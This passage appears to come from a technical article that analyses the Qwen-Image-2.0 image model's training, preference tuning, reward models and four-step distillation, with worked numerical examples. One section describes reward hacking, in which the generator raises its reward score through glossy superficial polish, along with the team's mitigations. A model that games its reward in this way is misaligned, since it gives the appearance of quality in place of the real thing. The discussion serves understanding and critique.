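| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
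| Resolution in pixels | 256 / 512 | 512 / 1,024 / 2,048 | 512 / 1,024 / 2,048 |
| Batch size (examples per step) | 32,000 / 16,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 |
| Generation to editing | 9:1 | 7:3 | 7:3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Total draws | 11.2 to 22.4 billion | 1 to 4 billion | 40 to 160 million |

In each step, the program draws a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. It falls to a fifth of its starting value in the second phase and to a tenth in the third, so that late training refines the model without undoing earlier training. The program also caps the gradient's length at 1. If an unusual batch produces a gradient of length 5, the program divides the gradient by 5.

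The last row of the table multiplies steps by batch size. In pre-training, 700,000 steps would make 22.4 billion draws at a batch size of 32,000 examples and 11.2 billion at 16,000. The true total is somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated exactly because the team does not report how many steps it spent at each resolution.

These figures count every time training used a picture, so the number of distinct pictures is smaller if training repeated pictures, as is usual. If the collection were the size of *Mage-Flow*'s, 1.3 billion pairs, pre-training would have used each pair about 9 to 17 times. The team does not give the collection's size, so the actual number of repeats cannot be calculated.

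Continual pre-training, the second phase, may have needed as much computation as pre-training, or more, with only a small fraction as many draws from the training data. Each doubling of the resolution quadruples the pixels in a picture but only halves the batch, so each step processes twice as many pixels. A step processes about 2.1 billion pixels at a resolution of 256 and 16.8 billion at 2,048. In total, pre-training processed roughly 1.5 to 2.9 quadrillion pixels, and continual pre-training processed 1.0 to 4.2 quadrillion.

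A model can learn what objects look like and how scenes fit together from low-resolution images, which take little compute, but it can't learn to draw long text from them. If 1,000 characters filled a 256 by 256 picture, each would be about 8 pixels wide, and four of them would share a single position in the latent. At 2,048 pixels, each would be eight times as wide. The model must have learned to draw dense slides mainly in the second phase and afterwards, though it may have learned single words earlier.

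A middle phase of this kind is now common. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists Seedream 4.0, Wan-Image, Z-Image and several other models that train on better data between general pre-training and fine-tuning.

The share of editing examples rises from 10 per cent in pre-training to 30 per cent in continual pre-training. Applied to the whole of each phase, these shares imply 1.1 to 2.2 billion draws of editing examples in pre-training and another 0.3 to 1.2 billion in continual pre-training. But the first data stage contains no editing examples, so the share can't be 10 per cent throughout pre-training. That figure may be an average, in which case the next two stages used a higher share. If the first stage took half the steps, with equal batches, the share in the other half would have been 20 per cent. Alternatively, the 10 per cent may apply only once editing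 data is introduced, in which case the pre-training total would be lower.

Supervised fine-tuning is very short by comparison. The team used it mainly to make pictures more attractive, and selected examples from many categories with strict filters and by hand. Training uses the same flow-matching method throughout, so fine-tuning differs in its examples and its smaller adjustments.

### Sorting failures by cause

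The team also describes a system for finding and repairing the model's weaknesses between rounds of training, which it calls a "data flywheel". The system gathers failures from standard evaluations, deliberate searches for bad results, and feedback from users. An automatic sorting step assigns each failure to one of three causes, and each cause has its own repair:

- **Reward.** Reinforcement learning, the later tuning on human preferences, has not corrected the behaviour. The system adjusts the rewards.
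- **Missing knowledge.** The model has seen too few similar examples. The system searches for relevant data and builds an extra training set.
- **Prompt.** The model can do the task but misunderstood the request. The system improves the prompt enhancer's rewriting.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks for a village wedding with someone playing the suona, a Chinese double-reed wind instrument with a flared metal bell, and the model draws a trumpet. The team doesn't explain how the sorting step decides, but one sensible test would be to describe the instrument in detail and try again. If the model then draws a suona, the original prompt was at fault, and the enhancer should learn to add such a description.

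If the model still draws a trumpet, the system can search the training data using vector retrieval, which represents each item as a list of numbers and finds the items with the most similar lists. Finding thousands of trumpets and only a handful of suonas would confirm that the model lacks knowledge of suonas. The system would then collect and vary prompts about suonas, along with source pictures and editing instructions, such as replacing a trumpet with a suona. People review the new set and remove mistakes. After the next round of training, the system evaluates the updated model and can use the wedding prompt as a test.

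If the training data contained many suonas and the model drew them correctly before reinforcement learning but not afterwards, the reward would be the more likely cause of the error. Xu and colleagues set reward weights separately for each category of prompt, which suggests a possible fix. Accuracy counts for more in typography, for example, and facial detail counts for more in portraits.

The search retrieves prompts for generation and instructions with their source pictures for editing. Training also requires finished pictures, and the team does not say where these come from. A model that can't draw a suona can't produce training pictures of one. The finished pictures could come from a further search of real photographs or from another company's image generator, though using another company's generator would bring in the kind of data that the team avoided in 2025.

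The system's three causes also don't cover every failure. It has no category for letters that the compressor blurs, and neither more examples nor a better prompt would fix the decoder. Many failures have several causes at once, such as when a word is rare in the training data and the rewrite makes it vague.

The idea extends earlier practice. For the first Qwen-Image, the team analysed errors, identified weak categories and searched for more pictures to fill them. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes similar searches for rare subjects at other developers. The automatic sorting and the link to the reward and the prompt enhancer are new.

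The team calls the review of new data the only manual step in the system. Elsewhere in training, people also helped select the fine-tuning pictures and provided the judgments used to train the reward models.

The team writes that the system reduces engineering work and improves the model's ability to handle unfamiliar requests, but gives no measurements, such as how many failures the system processed, how often it sorted them correctly, how many rounds it ran or how much the model improved. A fair test would set aside some failures of each kind, repair the rest and check whether the ones set aside also improved. Without this separation, a system that collects failures from standard evaluations could raise scores on those evaluations without helping much elsewhere.

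### Undisclosed data and hardware

The team disclosed more about the training data for the first Qwen-Image than for Qwen-Image-2.0. It reported collecting "billions" of captioned pictures. About 55 per cent showed nature and everyday objects, 27 per cent design and art, and 13 per cent people, and the other 5 per cent were synthetic. The team also published an example of its captioning instructions.

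The Qwen-Image-2.0 team doesn't say how many images are in its training set or what share of them is synthetic. The "billions of images" in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* refer only to the compressor's training. The team doesn't identify the sources of its pictures or say whether it had licences for them. It collects feedback from people who use the model online, but doesn't say whether their prompts and uploaded pictures can become training data.

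The Qwen-Image-2.0 report also omits the chip type, number of chips and training time, so outsiders can't calculate what the training cost. They can't estimate it reliably from the number of steps either, because the report doesn't give the size of the transformer or the number of tokens per picture. In 2025, the team described how it divided its earlier model among chips and reported that one training set-up used 71 gigabytes of memory on each.

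## Fine-tuning on human preferences

Flow matching trains the transformer to reproduce its training data, but the loss is a poor measure of what people like. A sixth finger ruins a portrait but adds little to the squared error, because it changes only a small patch of the latent. After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen team therefore used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates several pictures for each prompt. Reward models, which are networks trained on human judgments to predict how people would rate a picture, score each one. Training then makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more probable.

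The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes this stage only briefly. In the June companion report, Xu and colleagues explain the method in much more detail and give scores from before and after fine-tuning.

### Five reward models

In May, the team listed three reward models for generating images and two for editing them.

| Task | Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Aesthetic | Composition, lighting, texture and overall artistic coherence |
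| Generation | Image-text alignment | Whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for |
| Generation | Portrait | Anatomy, facial proportions, and realistic skin and hair |
| Editing | Instruction following | Whether the model made the requested change |
| Editing | Visual consistency | Whether everything else kept its identity, shape and position |

Xu and colleagues built most of their reward models by fine-tuning Qwen vision-language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The alignment model first checks that the picture has the right objects in the right numbers, then checks their attributes, then their positions, and finally actions and poses. If the prompt asks for three red tulips and the picture has two, the score is low even if the picture is beautiful. The portrait model checks for wrong finger counts and distorted features. It also scores "facial attractiveness",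 which was not in the May description.

Editing is harder to score. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (Ma, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that the judge has to consider the source picture, the instruction and the result together. The right balance between changing and preserving also varies by type of edit. Replacing the background changes most of the picture, while correcting a spelling should change almost none of it.

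The Qwen team found that its visual consistency reward often missed small changes in a person's face, so in June it added a separate face-identity scorer. It's unclear whether the team kept the old reward, because the June report lists only instruction following and face identity as rewards for the editing model but elsewhere still refers to a visual consistency assessment. If the team dropped the old reward, little would stop the model from changing parts of an image that the user didn't ask it to change.

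### Scoring pictures or ranking them

People can judge pictures for a reward model in two ways. In pairwise annotation, they see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model $R$ then learns to give the chosen picture $x_w$ a higher score than the rejected picture $x_l$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x_w)-R(x_l))}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. If the chosen picture scores one point higher, the probability is 73 per cent.

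In pointwise annotation, people give each picture its own score $y$ from 1 to 5, and the model learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = (R(x)-y)^2$$

The team's reward model outputs a probability for each of the five scores, and the reward is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. Two pictures can therefore receive different rewards during training even if both rewards would round to 4.

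The team trained two reward models from the same vision-language model, one to score individual images (pointwise) and one to choose the better of two, then used each to tune the image generator. They report that pointwise scoring led to finer textures and fewer flaws. They attribute this to scores recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two is better.

The evidence is a set of pictures from three prompts, and the explanation is incomplete. GRPO compares each picture only with the others in its group, so it discards the absolute level that pointwise scores provide. Those scores could still help by showing how much better one picture is than another. The annotators' instructions also differed. Those giving scores rated quality and fidelity on prompts derived from portraits, while those choosing between pairs had to prioritize agreement with the prompt, then structural errors,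 texture and finally beauty. These differences could also have affected the result, although the team says the comparison isolates the training method.

Other work, however, favours pairwise judging. In the Qwen team's October study of prompt rewriting, a judge that compared pictures side by side agreed with people more often than one that scored each picture alone. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses pairwise judging, and five of its nine authors are listed as contributors to Qwen-Image-2.0. Its model writes scoring criteria and weights for each prompt, then applies them to both pictures. The 9-billion-parameter version for generation chose the same picture as people did in 72 to 84 per cent of cases on three tests, ahead of the specialised reward models it was compared with.

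A reward model that agrees with people on a fixed set of pictures may still give poor results in reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps producing new kinds of picture. Judging pictures in pairs also takes more work than scoring them separately, because a group of eight needs only eight scores but contains 28 pairs.

### Adding randomness to the sampler

GRPO makes good outputs more probable. This suits a language model, which assigns a probability to each token. An ordinary flow-matching sampler is deterministic, meaning the current latent fully determines the next one. Different starting noise still produces different pictures, but no step has a probability that training could raise or lower.

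Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues describe as background, adds a little fresh noise at each step. Its sampler follows

$$dx_t = \left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v\big)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw_t$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity, $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise and $dw_t$ is the random part. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current latent. The sampler removes slightly more of this old noise to make room for the new noise. In theory, the latents at every noise level then have the same overall distribution as before.

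The earlier one-number example had a clean value of 2, a noise value of −1 and a velocity of −3. At $t = 0.5$ the latent is 0.5, and a deterministic step of 0.25 takes it to 1.25. With $\sigma_t = 0.4$, the correction is 0.16 × (−1) = −0.16, so the velocity becomes −3.16. The next value is then drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 1.29 and standard deviation 0.2.

If the sampler draws 1.49 and the finished picture scores well, training moves the centre of the curve towards 1.49. Even a shift from 1.29 to 1.33 would make that draw about 20 per cent more probable. If the picture scores badly, training moves the centre away from 1.49.

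The Qwen team may not have used this sampler. The June report says that pictures for training came from a 40-step "ODE solver", which normally means a deterministic sampler. This would fit another method in the background section, DiffusionNFT, which does not need step probabilities. It takes a finished picture, mixes in new noise and compares the network's prediction with the true velocity $v$, as in ordinary flow matching. The loss is

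$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^2$$

$$v^{+} = \beta v_\theta + (1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the current prediction, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the change. $r$ is the picture's advantage on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). If $\beta = 1$, the old prediction is −2 and the true velocity is −3, a very good picture moves the prediction to −3, a very bad one moves it to −1, and an average one leaves it at −2.

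The team calls its framework "GRPO-based" but does not state which of these losses it used, so anyone reproducing the work would have to find out by experiment.

### Combining several rewards

A picture can follow its prompt well and still be ugly, so training needs a way to combine several scores. Xu and colleagues compute the advantage of picture $i$ separately for each reward and then take a weighted sum:

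$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of reward $k$ across the pictures for that prompt. Suppose four pictures receive the scores below, and the weights are 0.6 for alignment and 0.4 for aesthetics.

| Picture | Alignment | Aesthetics | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
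| A | 1 | 3.4 | −0.47 |
| B | 5 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| C | 5 | 3.0 | −0.22 |
| D | 5 | 3.2 | 0.35 |

If the program added up the weighted scores without normalising them, the large differences in alignment would outweigh the small ones in aesthetics. Normalising each reward separately gives it the influence its weight implies, but also magnifies tiny differences. Picture C follows the prompt perfectly, yet training makes it less probable because it scored 0.2 points lower than B and D for aesthetics. This happens even if the gap is just an error by the judge.

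### Guidance during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating images and updating the model's weights. Xu and colleagues also tried three arrangements for when to use classifier-free guidance (CFG) in this process.

With CFG in both stages, training became unstable and the pictures eventually became incoherent. Without CFG in either stage, the reward scores rose steadily, but the model got worse at rendering styles and famous faces. With CFG only when generating pictures, training stayed stable and the model kept these abilities. The team adopted this hybrid, which it had already described in May. It lets the reward models score pictures of the quality users would see, and the weight updates need only the pass with the prompt.

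The only published evidence for this comparison is pictures from four prompts. They can illustrate the large differences the team describes, but they don't show how often or how soon each failure occurred. The run without CFG is still informative because its reward scores improved as the model got worse. None of the reward models specifically checked whether a celebrity still looked right.

### Reward hacking

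In this kind of failure, which researchers call reward hacking, the generator raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A reward model has learned from a limited set of pictures, and reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HPS-v2.1, a widely used public reward model. Generators tuned on it tend to produce smooth, glossy pictures that score higher than people think they deserve.

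When the Qwen team trained on all 40 sampling steps, the model quickly began reward hacking, and its images got worse within a few rounds. The team therefore trained on only some of the steps, mostly the noisiest ones, which determine the layout. This left the model fewer ways to raise its reward by adding superficial polish.

The team also filtered the prompts. The base model generated a group of pictures for each prompt, and the team kept the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest combined reward exceeded a threshold. If every picture for "a red apple" scores between 4.6 and 4.7, the model can learn little from the prompt, but normalisation would turn that small gap into a strong signal.

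Finally, the team set separate reward weights for each prompt category, partly to keep the model from settling on a single style. In May, the team had described adjusting the weights during training to prevent any one reward from dominating. The June report omits the weights, the selected steps and the filter's threshold, and it has no experiment that removes one remedy at a time.

### Merging two teachers

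Tuning a model for generation can make it worse at editing, and vice versa. In June, the team trained two separate models, one on the generation rewards and one on the editing rewards. It then combined them using on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's corrections to the student's own outputs.

The student starts as a copy of the base model. It generates a picture in $N$ steps, and the program saves the latent $x_{t_n}$ at each step. For a generation request $c$, the program asks the generation teacher which velocity it would have predicted from each of those latents. For an edit, it asks the editing teacher. Training reduces the difference between the student's velocity $v_\theta$ and the teacher's $v_{\theta^*}$:

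$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

"On-policy" means that the latents come from the student. If the student starts to draw a cat with one ear in the wrong place, it learns from the teacher how to continue from that flawed latent. If the student were trained only on the teacher's latents, it might never encounter this mistake or learn to correct it.

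Xu and colleagues justify the loss with a known bound on the distance between the two models' pictures:

$$W_2 \le \left(\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\theta^*}\rVert^2\,dt\right)^{1/2} \exp\left(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\right)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far one collection of pictures would have to move to become the other. $L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between neighbouring latents. The integral containing the velocities is the on-policy loss in continuous form, so reducing the loss reduces the bound. But the bound may be very loose. If $L_t$ were 5 throughout, the exponential would multiply the velocity error by about 148. The bound therefore supports the choice of loss but doesn't guarantee that the student will closely match its teachers.

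This stage needs no reward models, and only one teacher has to be in the chip's memory at a time. It also builds the teachers' classifier-free guidance (CFG) into the student. Flow-OPD and DiffusionOPD are similar methods developed at about the same time, but they combined teachers for different generation rewards instead of joining generation with editing.

As an alternative to distillation, the team tried training one model on all the generation and editing rewards together. It reports that joint training improved on the base model, but that the distilled model produced sharper details, followed prompts better and kept faces more recognisable. This is plausible, because the two tasks can require conflicting changes to the weights. The conclusion of the June report says that "quantitative" evaluations also support the claim, but its table of scores and arena results do not include the jointly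 trained model. The published comparison consists of selected pictures, including only three portrait edits. The report also gives no separate scores for the two teachers, so outsiders can't tell how much quality was lost by merging them.

The May report describes one tuned model and does not mention a merger, separate teachers, or training on selected steps. Both reports call the resulting model Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, so the name may refer to two different sets of weights.

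### Scores before and after

In May, the team supported its claim of "consistent gains" only with pictures from before and after tuning. The June report adds scores from the team's own Qwen-Image-Bench.

| Area | Base model | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
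| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

All five areas improved. Creative generation, which has no reward model of its own, improved most, while aesthetics and alignment, which each have one, improved least. This is weak evidence against reward hacking, since a model that had only learned to raise its reward scores would probably have improved most in the areas those scores measure.

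The tuned model's score of 57.84 matches that of Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro in the benchmark's original ranking, so it is probably the model Alibaba sells under that name. The team does not say whether the prompt enhancer was on for either model. If it was on only for the tuned model, it could account for some or all of the gain.

Human voters also favoured the tuned model. Its Elo rating rose by 78 points for generation, from 1115 to 1193, and by 93 points for editing, from 1256 to 1349. By the Elo formula, the tuned model should win about 61 per cent of generation votes and 63 per cent of editing votes against the base model. The generation rating rose in all eight subcategories, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91).

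Xu and colleagues do not name the arena or give the number of votes or the margins of error. The base model's rating of 1115 is lower than the 1168 that the team quoted from LMArena in May, but the higher rating belonged to a commercial version from April, which may already have had some tuning. The two ratings may also come from different arenas.

The ratings and benchmark scores are good evidence that the complete procedure improved the model. They don't show how much of the improvement came from pointwise scoring, hybrid CFG or distillation, because the team published no numbers for models without them.

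### Narrower faces and styles

The Qwen team deliberately rewarded attractive faces, which can win a model more votes. Critics of preference tuning worry that this makes people in the pictures look alike and makes ordinary or unattractive faces harder to get.

The reward model scores each picture on its own, so being different from the others doesn't raise a picture's score. Suppose younger faces score 4.2 on average and older ones 4.1. *DiverseGRPO* (2025), a paper on preserving variety, predicts that if training continues on such scores without restraint, only the type of picture with the highest average reward will remain, in this case younger faces. In practice, developers stop early or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

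The closest experimental evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business. They tuned the image model FLUX with several methods, including Flow-GRPO, and tested it on 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones. In the table, a lower number for faces means more variety, while higher numbers are better in the other columns.

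| Version of FLUX | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Variety of layouts | Variety of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, one reward (HPS-v2.1) | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, two rewards (HPS-v2.1 and CLIP) | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, one reward | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

GRPO with a single reward cut the range of styles by three quarters and made faces more alike, even though the prompts asked for variety. Adding CLIP as a reward for matching the text restored the variety of faces but only part of the range of styles. The paper's own method avoided the loss by learning a correction for the reward model's bias towards glossy pictures.

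Fine-tuning on human preferences can push a model toward attractive faces because raters tend to favor them. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told 47 participants that they were ranking AI-generated faces, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect was stronger when they were asked to judge aesthetic preference rather than image quality. Four of the five public reward models tested in the study had a similar bias.

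The bias can override a prompt. When Mannering and colleagues asked the image model PixArt-α for an unattractive face, its pictures averaged 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After they adjusted the starting noise to increase the HPS-v2.1 score, the average rose to 0.87. In another test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all changes in apparent age were towards youth.

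Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a related effect with prompts that mentioned no race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They began with pictures of people who were not White and optimised them for several reward models. A classifier labelled 89 per cent of the people as White after optimisation for HPS, and 76 per cent after optimisation for ImageReward. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference data through reward models to tuned video generators.

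*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that a scorer seemed to prefer darker skin in synthetic pictures, but that this preference disappeared in tests on 210 real faces. The scorer was instead penalising any change to the original pixels. The paper still warns that such a scorer can disadvantage people whose appearance is rare in its training data.

None of these studies tested Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, and the most dramatic results came from optimising the starting noise of single pictures, not from the kind of training the Qwen team used. The team also combined several rewards, varied their weights by category and rejected the version without CFG because it lost styles, precautions that should help. Attractive faces can't explain the whole rise in Elo, since the largest gain was in 3D modelling.

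Two of the team's choices increase the risk of less varied images. The portrait reward directly favours attractiveness, a preference that most of the public reward models acquired by accident. The team also concentrated training on the noisiest steps to limit reward hacking, such as glossy textures. *DiverseGRPO* identifies those early steps as the most important for variety, so training on them may make faces and compositions more alike.

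Qwen-Image-Bench probably wouldn't detect a loss of variety because its judge scores each picture individually. A model that drew the same handsome doctor every time could still score well. The team could test for this by running Chen and colleagues' 3,200 prompts on both the base and tuned models, but it has published no measurement of variety for either.

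## Cutting generation from 40 steps to 4

An ordinary flow-matching model can run in four steps instead of 40, but its pictures get much worse. The path from noise to image is curved, as the earlier one-number example showed, so long straight steps miss its end. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss of quality on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model. The full sampler had an FID (lower is better) of 8.78 on captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Two samplers designed for speed scored 19.57 and 22.36 with four steps.

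The Qwen team therefore distilled a slower teacher into a separate student model, Qwen-Image-2.0-Distillation.

### Copying the path or matching the results

*Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into two families. In trajectory-based distillation, the student learns to cover in one step the distance the teacher covers in many. In the example with clean values of 2 and −2, the teacher starts at −1 and reaches −2 after enough steps. It first predicts a velocity of −1, but its average velocity over the whole path is −1 − (−2) = 1. A student that has learned this average can subtract 1 and reach −2 in one step. MeanFlow (2025) trains networks to predict such averages.

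This approach gives the student a definite target for every starting noise, but the student has to reproduce the teacher's entire mapping from noise to pictures, including any errors from the teacher's sampler. Wu, Li and colleagues write that results often get worse at very low step counts, particularly for large models.

Distribution matching drops the pairing. The student may turn a given noise into a different cat from the teacher's, as long as its cats, taken together, resemble the teacher's cats. The Qwen team chose a method of this kind, Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD), which Yin and colleagues introduced. It cites the method's stability in training and its record on different kinds of image model. (The on-policy distillation that the team used in June had another purpose, which was to merge two tuned models.)

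### Distribution Matching Distillation step by step

DMD needs three networks: the student, a frozen teacher, and an auxiliary model that keeps track of what the student currently produces. In the original method, all three start with the teacher's weights. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The student turns random noise $\epsilon$ into a clean latent $x_\theta$ for a prompt $c$.
2. The program picks a noise level $t$ and mixes in fresh noise $\xi$, giving $x_t = (1-t)\,x_\theta + t\,\xi$.
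3. The teacher and the auxiliary model both process this noisy latent, and the program works out a score from each prediction.
4. The program subtracts one score from the other and uses the difference to adjust the student's weights.
5. The auxiliary model trains on the student's pictures by ordinary flow matching, so that it keeps up with the changes.

A score in this sense has nothing to do with marks for quality. It is the direction in which a small change would raise the latent's probability fastest. The teacher's score, $s_{\text{real}}$, points towards latents that are more typical of the teacher, and the auxiliary model's score, $s_{\text{fake}}$, points towards latents that are more typical of the student. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives the gradient as

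$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DMD}} = \mathbb{E}_{c,\epsilon,\xi,t}\Big[\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t,t,c) - s_{\text{real}}(x_t,t,c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta x_\theta\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta x_\theta$ describes how the student's latent changes with its weights. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the latent towards what is typical of the teacher and away from what is merely typical of the student.

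Flow-matching networks predict velocities, but the conversion is simple. The network's estimate of the noise in a latent is $x_t + (1-t)v$, and the score is that estimate divided by $-t$. The difference between the two scores is therefore

$$s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}} = \frac{1-t}{t}\,(v_{\text{real}} - v_{\text{fake}})$$

If the two networks predict the same velocity, the student's weights stay as they are.

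Early in training, the student produces latents unlike those the teacher was trained on, so the teacher's score for them would be unreliable. Adding fresh noise blurs the student's latents and the teacher's until they overlap. The teacher's score alone would also pull every picture towards the nearest very typical one. Subtracting the student's own score, which the auxiliary model estimates, spreads the pictures out again.

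Three large networks take up a lot of memory. In *Intrinsic Distribution Matching*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate auxiliary network by using internal branches to estimate the difference between the scores. They tested this on the first Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters.

### An example with bell curves

Suppose that each picture is a single number. The teacher's outputs form a bell curve with mean $m_T$, and the student's form one with mean $m_S$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The score of a bell curve with mean $m$ at the point $x$ is $-(x-m)/\sigma^2$, which points back towards the mean. Before any noise, the difference is

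$$s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}} = -\frac{x-m_S}{\sigma^2} + \frac{x-m_T}{\sigma^2} = \frac{m_S - m_T}{\sigma^2}$$

The position $x$ cancels out, so every output gets the same push. Adding noise at level $t$ multiplies both means by $1-t$ and changes the variance to $(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2$, which gives

$$s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}} = \frac{1-t}{(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2}\,(m_S - m_T)$$

Let the teacher's mean be 2, the student's mean 5, the variance 1 and $t$ equal to 0.5. The fraction is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the difference is 3. If training can only shift the student's mean, and each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient, the mean falls from 5 to 4.7, then to 4.43. The gap shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 20 updates it is 0.36. This works only if the auxiliary model's estimate of the student's mean stays current. If the estimate were still 5 when the student's mean had reached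 2, the gradient would still be 3 and the next update would move the mean below 2.

The same calculation corrects a student whose outputs vary too little. If both curves have the same mean but the student's has a smaller variance, the push points away from the mean on both sides and widens the student's curve.

A teacher with two separate peaks causes more trouble. DMD approximately minimises the divergence

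$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\Vert\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S}\left[\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\right]$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities of an output under the student and the teacher. The average runs only over outputs that the student makes. If the teacher's outputs are split equally between −2 and 2, and the student makes only the ones near 2, the divergence is just log 2, or 0.69. Near 2 the two scores almost agree, except at high noise levels, so the student gets little indication that it is missing half the pictures.

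Yin and colleagues found this failure in practice and added a second loss, which compares the student's pictures with pictures the teacher had made from the same noise. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the student's FID was 2.62 with both losses and 5.61 without the second. The Qwen team describes only the matching gradient. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen-Image-2.0 among the models that use DMD2, a 2024 revision of the method that adds a discriminator, but the May report mentions no discriminator at this stage.

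### What guidance adds

The theory calls for the teacher's plain prediction, yet developers generally use its prediction with classifier-free guidance (CFG), because the results are far better. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examines what this substitution does. With a guidance scale $w$, the difference in the gradient splits into two parts:

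$$\big(s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{cond}}\big) - (w-1)\big(s_{\text{cond}} - s_{\text{uncond}}\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{cond}}$ and $s_{\text{uncond}}$ are the teacher's scores with and without the prompt. The first bracket is the matching term from the theory. The second pushes the student toward the prompt, whatever it generates.

In the bell-curve example, let the teacher's mean be 2 with the prompt and 0 without it, and let $w$ be 4. For a student at 5, the first bracket is 3 and the second part is 3 × 2 = 6. The total is 3 − 6 = −3, so the student moves up, away from the teacher's mean. It settles at 8, where the two parts cancel. Without the first bracket, the student would keep moving up indefinitely.

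*Decoupled DMD* reports similar results. Training on the guidance part alone quickly produced a usable few-step model, but its pictures became oversaturated and noisy, and training eventually collapsed. Training on the matching part alone gave reasonable pictures in four steps, but they were clearly worse than those from training on both parts. Training on both was stable and gave good pictures. Even a crude replacement for the matching part, which only kept the average and variance of each picture near normal values, prevented the collapse.

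The student therefore learns mainly to produce guided images in one pass per step, and "distribution matching" describes only part of the distillation. The Qwen team does not say whether it used CFG on the teacher during distillation, but it very probably did, since the base model depends heavily on CFG.

### One figure as evidence

The team writes that the student, using four steps, "produces results visually comparable to the 40-step teacher", and The Decoder repeated the claim. The team supports it with one figure that shows images from both models side by side, and gives no scores, votes, failure rates or timings for the comparison.

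If the text is accurate, the figure also compares the wrong pair of models. According to the text, the student learned from Qwen-Image-2.0-Base, but the figure compares it with Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and labels that model the teacher. Either the team also used the RL model in training and didn't report it, or the student in the figure is expected to match a better model than the one it learned from.

The figure also leaves out text rendering. The team lists it with portraits and landscapes among the abilities the student should keep, but the caption mentions only portraits, landscapes and natural scenes. Small letters are the most likely to suffer from a shortened process, because they tolerate less blur than something like a cloud.

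### Twenty times fewer passes, but less time saved

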